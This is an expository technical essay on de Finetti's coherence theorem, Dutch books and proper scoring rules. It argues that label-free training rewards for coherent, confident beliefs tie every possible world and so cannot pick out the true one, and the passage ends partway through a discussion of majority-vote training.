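# Why rewarding confident, coherent beliefs does not pick out the true ones

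## Background: credences, possible worlds and de Finetti's theorem

Probability theorists call a set of beliefs coherent when its probabilities are consistent with each other. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5 is incoherent, and anyone can see this without knowing anything about the weather. This makes coherence attractive to researchers who train artificial intelligence systems, because they increasingly ask these systems questions that no human can answer reliably. Some of their methods reward a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and can answer questions) for beliefs that are both coherent and confident. Whether such a reward favours true beliefs over false ones depends largely on a geometric result that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out in the 1930s.

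### Propositions, worlds and credences

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false. Let A be "the new railway line opens this year" and B "the line costs more than planned", and add a third proposition, "A and B". There are eight ways to mark three propositions as true (1) or false (0). Logic allows only four of them, because "A and B" has to be true when both of its parts are true and false otherwise. With the truth values in the order A, B, "A and B", the four are

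(0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

Each of these is a world, which is a logically consistent assignment of true or false to every proposition on the list. A world settles only whether the line opens and whether it overruns its budget. One of the four matches the facts, but no one can work out which by logic alone.

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person or model gives to a proposition. Three credences make a point in a cube with sides of length 1, and the worlds are four of the cube's eight corners. The weighted averages of these worlds, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1, fill a tetrahedron with the four worlds as its corners. For longer lists of propositions, the solid has more dimensions and usually more corners, and in general it is called the convex hull of the worlds. Credences are coherent exactly when they lie in this solid, which is called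 the coherent set. Each of its corners, or vertices, represents certainty that one particular world is the actual one.

The weight on a world works as its probability, and the credence in a proposition is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Coherent credences are therefore those that some probability distribution could produce. Predd, Osherson and colleagues prove this in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) and credit the result to de Finetti.

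Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in A, 0.7 in B and 0.38 in "A and B". Only the world (1, 1, 1) makes "A and B" true, so its weight must be 0.38. A is true in that world and in (1, 0, 0), so (1, 0, 0) must have the remaining 0.22. By the same reasoning, (0, 1, 0) has weight 0.32, which leaves 0.08 for (0, 0, 0). All four weights are positive, so the credences are coherent. If the credence in "A and B" were 0.2 instead, the first three weights would be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. These total 1.1, so the fourth would have to be −0.1. No permissible weighting exists, and (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) lies just outside one face of the tetrahedron.

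In this example the credences fix the weights because the worlds are the corners of a tetrahedron, but in other cases different weights can give the same credences. For A and B alone, the worlds are the four corners of a square, and the credences (0.5, 0.5) are the average of (0, 0) and (1, 1) and also the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

### Supervision without labels

Developers often train a model on questions paired with answers, or labels, that people have marked as correct. This fails where people are wrong or cannot tell which answer is correct. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) warn that a model that imitates human text may pick up human misconceptions, and that a model rewarded for answers that look right may learn errors its human raters cannot detect. In label-free supervision, developers try to do without human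 labels and ratings by computing a training signal from the model's own outputs or from its activations (the numbers inside the network while it processes a text).

Logic offers one such signal. Anyone who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup has to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, however good or bad the team is. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this example in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to show how people might find mistakes in a system that knows more than they do. If the two forecasts clash, at least one is wrong, although nobody can say which. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far above human level. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change the game, so even a beginner can recognise an error if the program's evaluation changes. Among 200,000 such positions,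 the evaluation changed by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, in about a fifth, and by more than 0.5 in roughly one in a thousand.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied the same approach to forecasting. They wanted to evaluate forecasters that are better than any human, on questions whose answers will not be known for years. They test forecasts against ten rules. The one for conjunctions is that the credence in "A and B" may not exceed the lower of the credences in A and in B, or fall below their sum minus 1. If a forecaster gives 0.6 to A and 0.7 to B, its credence in "A and B" can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6.

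Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, the less consistent ones also tended to be less accurate. The correlation between overall inconsistency and forecasting error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. They attribute part of this correlation to stronger models being better at both. In a second experiment, more relevant to training, they built a forecaster that asks itself related questions and adjusts its answers to remove inconsistencies. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. So inconsistency can be a useful sign of bad forecasting even if removing it does little to improve the forecasts.

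A forecaster can also pass consistency checks with little effort. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question satisfies three of their ten rules, including the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. They expect a wide range of rules to be hard to satisfy without a consistent picture of the world. This is too hopeful in one respect, because giving all the possible worlds equal weight satisfies every rule of probability at once. In the railway example, equal weights give (0.5, 0.5, 0.25), a point in the middle of the tetrahedron that can be worked out with some logic and no information about railways.

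Staying near the middle of the coherent set is hedging, which doesn't help anyone who wants an answer. Designers therefore also reward credences close to 0 or 1, as Burns and colleagues did in their method, contrast-consistent search.

### The theorem and its proof

De Finetti approached coherence through betting. Suppose a person has credence p in some proposition and regards p × S as the fair price of a ticket that pays S if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. At that price she will buy the ticket or sell it, and a sale counts as a purchase with a negative stake S. She also accepts any package of bets that she finds fair one by one. Write c for the list of her credences, w for a world and S for the list of stakes, one for each of n propositions. In world w her net result is

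S · (w − c) = S₁(w₁ − c₁) + … + Sₙ(wₙ − cₙ).

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses in every world, which means a choice of stakes that makes this sum negative for every w. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the danger only in passing, and it was de Finetti who gave the name "coherent" to credences that escape it. His theorem connects the bets with the geometry:

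*For finitely many propositions, credences escape every Dutch book exactly when they are a weighted average of worlds.*

One direction of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose c is a weighted average of worlds, and let S be any choice of stakes. Averaging the person's net results across the worlds with the same weights gives S · (c − c) = 0, because the weighted average of the worlds is c. Numbers that are all negative cannot average to zero, so the person breaks even or wins in at least one world.

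The other direction requires a method for choosing bets that works against any incoherent credences. Suppose the person's credences c lie outside the coherent set, and let g be the nearest point in that set, which exists because the set is closed and bounded. The stakes are then S = c − g, the vector from g to c.

For every world w, the product S · (w − g) is then zero or negative. To see why, suppose it were positive for some w, and walk from g a small fraction t of the way towards w. The walk stays inside the coherent set, because a weighted average of two coherent points is again coherent. At the end of it the squared distance to c is

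|c − g|² − 2t S · (w − g) + t² |w − g|².

For small t, the middle term outweighs the last one, so the walk ends at a point closer to c than g is. This is impossible, because g is the nearest point to c.

The person's result in any world w now follows from splitting w − c into two steps:

S · (w − c) = S · (w − g) − S · (c − g) ≤ −|c − g|².

She loses in every world, by at least the squared distance between her credences and the coherent set, which completes the proof. In the picture, the flat surface through g at right angles to S is called a separating hyperplane, because c lies strictly on one side and every world lies on the other side or on the surface itself. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) gives the same geometrical argument with the same stakes.

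For the incoherent credences (0.6, 0.7, 0.2), the nearest coherent point is about (0.567, 0.667, 0.233), and the recipe gives stakes of 1/30, 1/30 and −1/30. Multiplying the stakes by 30 makes the bets easier to follow. The person spends 0.6 on a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and 0.7 on a ticket that pays 1 if B is true. She sells a ticket on "A and B" for 0.2, so she has spent a net 1.1.

- If neither A nor B is true, she collects nothing and has lost 1.1.
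- If exactly one of them is true, she collects 1 and has lost 0.1.
- If both are true, she collects 2, pays out 1 on the ticket she sold, and has again lost 0.1.

This happens because the truth value of A plus that of B, minus that of "A and B", always equals the truth value of "A or B". The three tickets together are therefore worth the same as one ticket on "A or B". She paid 1.1 for them, but that ticket can never be worth more than 1. Negri (2018) uses the same identity to build Dutch books in *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability*.

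The same three bets cost 0.92 at the coherent credences (0.6, 0.7, 0.38). They win 0.08 in three of the worlds and lose 0.92 in (0, 0, 0). The earlier weights put 0.92 on the three winning worlds together and 0.08 on the losing one, so the weighted gains and losses cancel, as the first half of the proof requires.

A Dutch book must lose the bettor money in *every* world, which matters when beliefs are certain. Someone with credence 1 in A will pay 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true. She gets her money back if A is true and loses it if A is false. Negri calls a set of bets like this, which never wins and sometimes loses, a weak Dutch book. When there are two or more worlds, every vertex of the coherent set is open to a weak Dutch book. A stricter test that also forbade weak Dutch books would therefore rule out certainty about the true world as well as the false ones, so it would not help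 tell them apart.

Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem makes incoherence irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can decline to bet, and that a bookmaker who reversed the stakes would give her a sure gain. These objections concern what one ought to believe and do not affect the mathematics. Another of the encyclopedia's examples matters more in practice. Someone who cannot tell whether a complicated logical truth is one may sensibly give it a credence of 0.5, which exposes her to a sure loss. To be coherent, a reasoner must know which assignments logic permits, and working that out can take people and computers a lot of work.

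### The cost of checking

Listing the worlds takes a minute with three propositions, but 30 unrelated propositions give more than a billion worlds, and each additional one doubles the number. Computer scientists use the term probabilistic satisfiability for the problem of deciding whether any distribution over worlds produces a given set of probabilities for a list of logical formulas. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, traces the problem to George Boole in 1854 and explains that, by de Finetti's theorem, it is the same problem as deciding whether a Dutch book exists.

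The problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, since k formulas never need more than k + 1 worlds with positive weight, and checking only requires adding up those weights. But most computer scientists expect that no method can find a solution quickly in every case. Ordinary logical satisfiability, the problem of whether a set of formulas can all be true together, is the special case in which every probability equals 1. The probabilistic version can be hard even for kinds of formula where the ordinary version is easy.

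In practice, testers check small groups of questions against fixed rules, as Paleka and colleagues did, and such tests can miss inconsistencies that appear only in larger groups. In one of Finger's examples, a doctor supposes that every patient with a certain disease carries at least two of three genes, while surveys find each gene in 60% of patients. The figures for any two genes are consistent with this hypothesis, which implies that every patient has at least one of the two, because two genes at 60% each can cover all patients. The figures for all three are inconsistent with it, because patients would carry 1.8 genes on average when each is supposed to carry at least two. A checker that looked only at pairs would pass these credences, even though Finger gives bets on which someone holding them would lose in all eight combinations of the genes.

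### Accuracy instead of bets

Betting is an odd foundation for a theory of belief, and a second argument replaces money with accuracy. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The usual measure is the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between credences and truth values, so lower scores are better. In the notation of the proof, this penalty is |w − c|² for credences c in world w.

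The philosopher James M. Joyce gave the first argument of this kind in 1998. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* recounts how he listed conditions that a measure of inaccuracy ought to satisfy, then proved that under any such measure, for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate in every world. Predd and colleagues proved a two-sided result for all continuous "proper" scoring rules. A rule is proper if people expect the best score when they report what they believe. For someone with a credence of 0.6, the expected Brier penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the truth value (1 or 0) instead of the square of that distance, the expected penalties would be 0.48 and 0.47, so that rule is improper.

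Predd and colleagues proved that for any incoherent credences, some coherent credences have a lower penalty in every world. They also proved that if credences are coherent, no others have an equal or lower penalty in every world. They assumed that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate propositions, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that much weaker conditions are enough.

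For the Brier score, the proof follows from the geometry above. Let g again be the coherent point nearest to an incoherent c. Since (c − g) · (w − g) is never positive, |w − c|² is at least |w − g|² + |c − g|², so moving from c to g lowers the penalty in every world by at least |c − g|². For the second part, take coherent credences c and any different credences h. If we average over the worlds using the weights that produce c, the penalty of h exceeds that of c by |h − c|², so h has a higher penalty than c in at least one world.

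The penalties in the railway example, rounded to three places, are:

| World | Incoherent (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) | Nearest coherent point (0.567, 0.667, 0.233) | Coherent (0.6, 0.7, 0.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.994 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.690 | 0.687 | 0.794 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.490 | 0.487 | 0.594 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.890 | 0.887 | 0.634 |

The nearest coherent point scores better in every row, as it must, but in three of the four rows the improvement is about 0.003, so repairing an incoherence can improve the score very little. The guarantee also applies only to the total score over the group of propositions, and an individual credence may move away from the truth. That probably helps to explain why Paleka and colleagues' self-correcting forecaster did not become reliably more accurate, since it corrected a whole group of forecasts but returned only one.

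The credences in the last column, (0.6, 0.7, 0.38), are coherent, but in three of the four worlds they are less accurate than the incoherent ones. The theorem shows that *some* coherent credences are better than an incoherent believer's, but it gives her no reason to think that any particular coherent credences are.

For a finite list of propositions, the betting test and the accuracy test admit the same credences. *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (Steeger 2018) uses estimates from quantum theory to show that the two tests can admit different credences in infinite settings. In the finite case, both tests separate coherent credences from incoherent ones, but neither ranks the coherent ones. A believer who is certain that the line will open and will overrun its budget holds the credences (1, 1, 1). If neither happens, her penalty is 3, the highest possible for three propositions, while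 the incoherent believer from the table gets 0.89. She is still coherent, and no rival does better in every world, because her penalty is zero in the world (1, 1, 1).

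## Why a confidence reward is satisfied equally by every world

A reward for coherence alone accepts every point of the railway tetrahedron, including the uninformative ones near the middle. Adding a reward for confidence leaves only the four corners, which all get the same score. The proof is short and works for any finite list of propositions.

Training usually minimises a loss, a number that is lower the closer a model comes to what its designer wants. For a list of credences c, let the loss be

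L(c) = I(c) + λ U(c).

The first term, I(c), is the squared distance from c to the coherent set, so it is zero for coherent credences and positive for all others. Any other measure with that property would also work. U(c) measures uncertainty, and the positive number λ sets its weight. Kaarel Hänni proposed using this general form to search a model for features, which extends the method of Burns and colleagues from negation to all the rules of probability.

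### Measuring uncertainty

U(c) adds up a penalty for each credence p in the list. Three penalties are common:

- the entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is measured in bits
- the product p(1 − p)
- the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is the chance of error that someone with credence p expects if she guesses the likelier answer

All three peak at p = 0.5, with values of 1, 0.25 and 0.5 respectively. They are zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between, so U(c) is zero exactly when every credence is 0 or 1.

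Burns and colleagues use a version of the confidence reward for pairs of statements. If a model gives credence p to a statement and q to its negation, the loss is (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)². The first term is zero when both credences are 0.5, and the second is zero when both are 0. Their sum is zero only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the model is certain of one statement and rejects the other.

### Why the worlds tie

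Neither part of L can be negative, so the loss is zero exactly when I(c) and U(c) are both zero. Every world meets this condition, because it is coherent and all its entries are 0 or 1.

Nothing else meets it. Suppose c has zero loss. Then c is coherent, so by de Finetti's theorem it is a weighted average of worlds. If the credence in some proposition is 1, that proposition has to be true in every world with positive weight, since a single exception would pull the average below 1. If the credence is 0, the proposition has to be false in all of them. The worlds with positive weight therefore agree about every proposition on the list. That means there is only one such world, and c is that world. This proves the central result:

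*For every positive λ, the credences with zero loss are exactly the worlds.*

Here are the values for the railway example (A: the line opens this year; B: it costs more than planned):

| Credences in A, B, "A and B" | Incoherence I | Sum of p(1 − p) | Total entropy (bits) | Sum of the smaller of p and 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
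| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre: (0.5, 0.5, 0.25) | 0 | 0.6875 | 2.81 | 1.25 |
| Middle of an edge: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Certain but illogical: (1, 1, 0) | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is one of the cube's four logically inconsistent corners. Its loss is 1/3 for every λ, but the choice of λ can still affect training. With the p(1 − p) penalty and λ above 2/3, every small step away from (1, 1, 0) raises the loss, so a method that only takes small steps that lower the loss can get stuck there. A badly chosen λ can leave a model with inconsistent beliefs, but no choice of λ makes one world score better than another.

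### Why hedging scores worst

Entropy and p(1 − p) are strictly concave, so their graphs are arches. At a weighted average of different points, a strictly concave function is higher than the same weighted average of its values at those points. Every coherent point that isn't a corner is a weighted average of two or more corners, so its penalty is higher than the weighted average of their penalties, and so higher than the lowest of them. A strictly concave penalty on such a solid can therefore have its minima only at corners.

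At a fraction t of the way along the edge from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), all three credences equal t and the p(1 − p) penalties add up to 3t(1 − t). This total rises from 0 to 0.75 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. Moving from the midpoint to t = 0.4 or t = 0.6 lowers the total by the same amount, 0.03, although the two directions lead to opposite conclusions about the railway.

No point has a higher penalty than that midpoint, because each of its credences is as uncertain as possible. The centre of the tetrahedron has a slightly lower penalty, since its credence of 0.25 in "A and B" is closer to 0 than to 1. If the list contains only independent statements and their negations, the centre is the worst coherent point, with a credence of 0.5 in every statement.

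Concavity explains why the minima are at corners, but they tie because the penalties are the same at 0 and 1. The squared minimum that Burns and colleagues use isn't concave, and their two solutions still tie. A designer could break the tie by adding a small penalty for every proposition that the model believes. The loss would then favour (0, 0, 0), in which the line doesn't open. But if someone reworded A as "the line does not open this year", the same penalty would favour a world in which it does.

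### What the loss leaves undetermined

Call the true world w*. The loss is zero at w* and at every other world, so a model with zero loss may be right about everything or wrong about a great deal. The formula for the loss does not include w*, so any given set of credences has the same loss whether the railway line opens on time or the government cancels it. Knowing the loss at every point of the cube therefore gives no evidence about which world is true. This is the identifiability gap, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves a version of it for contrast-consistent search.

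The same gap appears in neurosymbolic learning, where researchers train a neural network using logical rules. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) give the example of a network that recognises traffic lights and a rule that red and green are never on together. The rule allows three worlds: red only, green only, or neither. They point out that it determines which worlds are possible but not which one is correct.

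They also show that confidence can arise without an explicit reward for it. If the network treats the two lights as independent, the probability that both are on is the product of its two credences. To satisfy the rule fully, it must make that product zero, which means becoming certain that one particular light is off. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes this explanation and attributes the confidence to a truncated form of the loss. Under either explanation, the rule gives the network no reason to believe that one light is off rather than the other.

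Hänni found a similar problem in searching for a model's preferences. One could look for a feature that ranks gambles according to the axioms of rational choice, but ranking them by the expected value of any quantity would satisfy those axioms, even if the quantity were the number of letters in a prize's name.

### Counting the candidates

Propositions are logically independent when the truth values of some never determine the truth value of another. A list of n such propositions has 2ⁿ worlds, where a world is one way of making each proposition true or false. The answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question provides one bit of information and halves the number of candidate worlds, so identifying one world takes n bits. The loss provides none of these bits because it is the same for every world.

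When propositions are logically related, the number of bits needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of worlds. The railway example has three propositions but only four worlds, so it takes two bits, one for whether the line opens and one for whether it overruns its budget. The traffic light has three worlds, so it takes about 1.6 bits. Adding "A and B" to a list that already contains A and B gives the model one more credence to get right without adding any worlds.

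The tied worlds can differ widely in accuracy. Ten independent propositions have 1,024 worlds. One is right about all ten, one is wrong about all ten, and 252 are right about exactly five. When a model is certain of a world, its Brier score is the number of propositions it gets wrong. The scores therefore range from 0 to 10, even though L is zero for every world. Picking one of these worlds at random would get five propositions right on average, the same as tossing a coin for each.

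Correct labels can leave some of this ambiguity in place if they cover only a model's conclusions. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a network that has to recognise two bits when the training labels record only whether the bits differ. A network that mistakes every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 always gives the correct final answer, because flipping both bits doesn't change whether they differ. The number of such solutions grows rapidly as more combinations lead to the same label. According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), under mild assumptions, the networks with the lowest loss are the weighted averages of the solutions that make a definite choice. Coherent beliefs are likewise the weighted averages of worlds.

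### Proper scoring rules need outcomes

A proper scoring rule might seem to solve the problem, since it discourages people from exaggerating their confidence. But it does so only when a real outcome enters the calculation. Suppose that an event has probability q and a forecaster reports r. Her expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability, and it is zero when r = q. The second term reflects how unpredictable the event is, and she can't change it. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, the average total penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

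Label-free training has no outcomes and therefore no q. If the designer replaces q with the model's own credence, q equals r by definition. The first term, which penalized exaggeration, is then always zero, leaving r(1 − r), one of the uncertainty penalties above. A credence of 0.7 still receives a penalty of 0.21, but a credence of 1 now receives none, so the remaining term rewards exaggeration.

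Choosing a different scoring rule doesn't help. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −log₂ of the probability given to what actually happened. It becomes the entropy penalty if we average it using the model's own credences instead of scoring the actual outcome. Predd and colleagues prove that for every proper rule, the penalty a forecaster expects, given her own credence, is a strictly concave function of that credence. If the rule also gives no penalty for a perfect forecast, this function is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster is certain.

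These rules work as intended when labels are available. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies them to a language model's stated confidence that its answer is correct, and checks the answer against a known correct one. A model that is sure of a wrong answer therefore scores worse than one that is unsure of it.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. A forecast is sharp, or confident, when it concentrates probability on few possibilities. Forecasts are calibrated when they agree statistically with what happens, so that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Sharpness can be measured from the forecasts alone, but checking calibration also requires the outcomes.

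Calibration alone would allow hedging. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) describes events whose probabilities vary evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If a forecaster always answers 0.5, her calibration error shrinks towards zero as the forecasts accumulate, even though she never distinguishes one event from another.

Gneiting and colleagues illustrate both halves of their principle with imaginary forecasters. Each day, a number μ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the day's outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and gives the second distribution as the forecast. Another forecaster ignores μ and always gives the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. In a simulation of 10,000 draws, the two were indistinguishable on a standard calibration test, but the ideal forecaster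 is sharper.

A third forecaster gets the sign wrong and centres every forecast on −μ instead of μ. No measure of sharpness could detect his error, because his forecasts are exactly as sharp as the ideal forecaster's. Over time they even average out to the correct long-run distribution. The error shows up only when someone compares each day's outcome with the forecast for that day. He closely resembles a model that puts all its probability on a false world.

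Gneiting and colleagues only conjectured that their principle leads to ideal forecasts. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) credits a proof to Tsyplakov in 2011 and explains that for suitably calibrated forecasts, minimising the loss is the same as maximising sharpness. For the Brier score, this follows from the formula above. If events given probability r happen with frequency r, the average penalty for those forecasts is r(1 − r), so reducing uncertainty while staying calibrated improves accuracy. A confidence reward therefore makes sense for a model that is calibrated and remains so during training. Coherence can't replace calibration because, like sharpness, it depends only on the credences.

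Methods for improving calibration without labels offer limited guarantees. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) shows that any label-free adjustment could worsen the score on an individual question unless the answer is already certain. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a weaker but better-calibrated model to improve a strong one. They can guarantee an improvement if and only if no pattern of outcomes would make both models calibrated. The information about the world then comes from the weaker model's calibration, which someone must have established or assumed.

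### Why rewarding confidence can still work

Confidence rewards sometimes make models more accurate, even if they carry no information about truth. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that training language models only to be more confident in their own text raised their scores on several mathematics tests and a science test. Some of the largest gains came from models that had scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions, so part of the improvement probably wasn't in reasoning. But models that already followed instructions improved too.

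The experiments also found that confidence and accuracy were highly correlated. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that confidence rewards depend on this correlation and that confidence alone is not enough. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several such rewards, including rewards for low entropy and for the probability of the whole answer. It finds that all of them strengthen the preferences a model already has, which helps when the model is confident about the right answers and does damage when it isn't. The useful information was in the model before the confidence reward was applied.

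That information can be missing even when a method appears confident. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to two parts of a language model, the encoder that processes the question and the decoder that produces the answer. The encoder's credences were much closer to 0 and 1, but only 52.3% of the resulting answers were correct, compared with 97.8% for the decoder.

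## What decides which world the optimiser reaches

If a loss gives every world the same score, it doesn't determine which world training reaches. The optimiser's starting credences and its fixed rule for changing them together determine that, apart from any noise in the training. Two reasonable rules can start from the same credences and lead to certainty about different worlds.

### Two rules, one starting point

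In the railway example, the coherent credences are 0.6 that the line opens this year (A), 0.7 that it costs more than planned (B), and 0.38 that both happen. The four possible worlds therefore have weights of 0.38 (both true), 0.32 (only B), 0.22 (only A) and 0.08 (neither).

The *power rule* changes these weights. It raises each one to a power β greater than 1, then divides by the total so that they add up to 1 again. For β = 4, the powers are 0.02085, 0.01049, 0.00234 and 0.00004, with a total of 0.03372. Dividing by that total gives the third row of this table:

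| β | Both true | B only | A only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

"Both true" starts with about 1.19 times the weight of "B only", and the rule also raises this ratio to the power β. A β of about 27 makes the model 99% certain that both are true. A large enough β always makes the model nearly certain of the world that started with the most weight, however small its lead.

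The *descent rule* changes the credences directly, by projected gradient descent on the uncertainty penalty, the sum of p(1 − p). Each small step goes in the direction that lowers the penalty fastest, and if a step leaves the coherent set, the rule returns to the nearest coherent point. The slope of p(1 − p) is 1 − 2p, so each credence changes at a rate of 2p − 1, which moves it away from 0.5. The credences in A, B and "A and B" are written a, b and c.

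1. At the start, the speeds are 0.2, 0.4 and −0.24, so a and b rise while c falls. Coherence requires c to be at least a + b − 1, and the two sides meet at (0.619, 0.738, 0.357). The weight on "neither" is now zero.
2. Any further step in the same direction would leave the coherent set. Returning to the nearest coherent point takes 1/3 off the speeds of a and b and adds 1/3 to that of c, which makes them −0.095, 0.143 and 0.048. The credence in A, which had been rising, now falls. The point slides across this face of the tetrahedron until b reaches 1, at (0.444, 1, 0.444).
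3. Only "B only" and "both true" still have any weight. Since a and c are equal and below 0.5, both fall to zero, and the rule stops at (0, 1, 0).

The penalty falls throughout, from 0.686 to 0.659, then 0.494, then 0. The descent rule drives the belief to certainty that the line will not open this year, and the power rule drives it to certainty that the line will, though neither rule uses any information about railways.

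The two rules reach different worlds because the power rule goes to the heaviest world, while the descent rule in this case goes to the nearest corner. That corner is "B only", at a squared distance of 0.594 from the start, compared with 0.634 for "both true". If we keep the credences of 0.6 and 0.7 and vary the third, the power rule reaches "both true" whenever the third is above 0.35, while the descent rule reaches it only when the third is above 0.40.

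The world that the descent rule reaches also depends on which propositions are listed. With only A and B listed, both credences start above 0.5 and rise to 1, so the rule ends at "both true". Adding "A and B" to the list changes the result, although it adds no information about the railway.

Rounding each credence to 0 or 1 separately can produce inconsistent beliefs. For example, credences of 0.6 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.3 in "A and B" are coherent, since they follow from putting weight 0.3 on each of "both true", "A only" and "B only" and 0.1 on "neither". Rounding them gives 1, 1 and 0, which means treating A and B as both true but "A and B" as false.

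Both rules stay coherent from this start, but neither readily settles on one world. Three worlds tie for heaviest, so the power rule approaches (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and never becomes certain. The descent rule reaches (0.5, 0.5, 0), halfway between "A only" and "B only", where the slope along the edge is zero. A tiny rounding error would then determine whether the line opens.

### The sharpening theorem

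A language model's starting belief is the distribution over answers it learned before label-free training. Audrey Huang and colleagues gave the standard account of what this training does in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). On their account, a model that learns from its own judgement gains no new information. It *sharpens*, concentrating probability on the responses it already rated most likely. This can still be useful, because a good response that the model rates highly but rarely produces becomes easier to obtain.

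He et al. prove a version of this for majority voting, a common reward in label-free reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model samples responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. With majority voting, the model answers the same question several times, and each response earns 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The most common answer may have far less than half the votes.

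Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the current distribution. Let k be the weight of this penalty. The best possible update then multiplies the probability of every response that gives the majority answer by e^(1/k) and rescales the total to 1. If the majority answer has probability p, its new probability is

p e^(1/k) / (p e^(1/k) + 1 − p).

Suppose a model's possible answers are the four railway worlds, with the weights given above, and k = 1. "Both true" is the most probable answer, and successive updates take it from 0.38 to 0.62, 0.82, 0.92 and 0.97. Real training covers only part of this distance at each step, which makes it slower without changing the destination. The theorem can be put as follows:

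*If the majority answer never changes and every update makes real progress towards the best one, the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1.*

The probability of all other answers eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round. Responses that reach the winning answer in different ways keep their original proportions. The theorem doesn't depend on whether the winning answer is correct, so if the model's most probable answer is false at the start, the probability of that answer still approaches 1.

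He and colleagues checked the two assumptions by training on each of four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 sampled responses per step. The majority answers started with 7% to 15% of the probability and had 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps, and none changed. With the eight samples that the main experiments use, a less probable answer could more easily win a close vote.

The paper claims that all such rewards sharpen the initial distribution, which is more than this proof shows. For rewards that rise with the probability of the response, it sketches a proof and relies on experiments for the remaining conditions. The sketch doesn't cover self-certainty, which rewards a model for making very uneven word-by-word predictions, because an improbable response can also score well.

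The way training programs scale rewards can add to the pressure to agree with the majority. *JURY-RL* (2026) analyses majority voting under GRPO, a popular algorithm that subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. When seven of eight responses agree, each of the seven receives a signal of about 0.38 and the eighth receives −2.65, even if it is the only correct one. As agreement approaches 100%, the reward for agreeing shrinks to zero and the penalty for disagreeing grows without limit.

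### Improvement, then collapse

The theorem predicts that the model will become certain, but not how its accuracy will change as it does. To find out, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with the majority-vote reward. At first, its scores on three sets of competition problems matched or exceeded those from training with correct answers. The scores then fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

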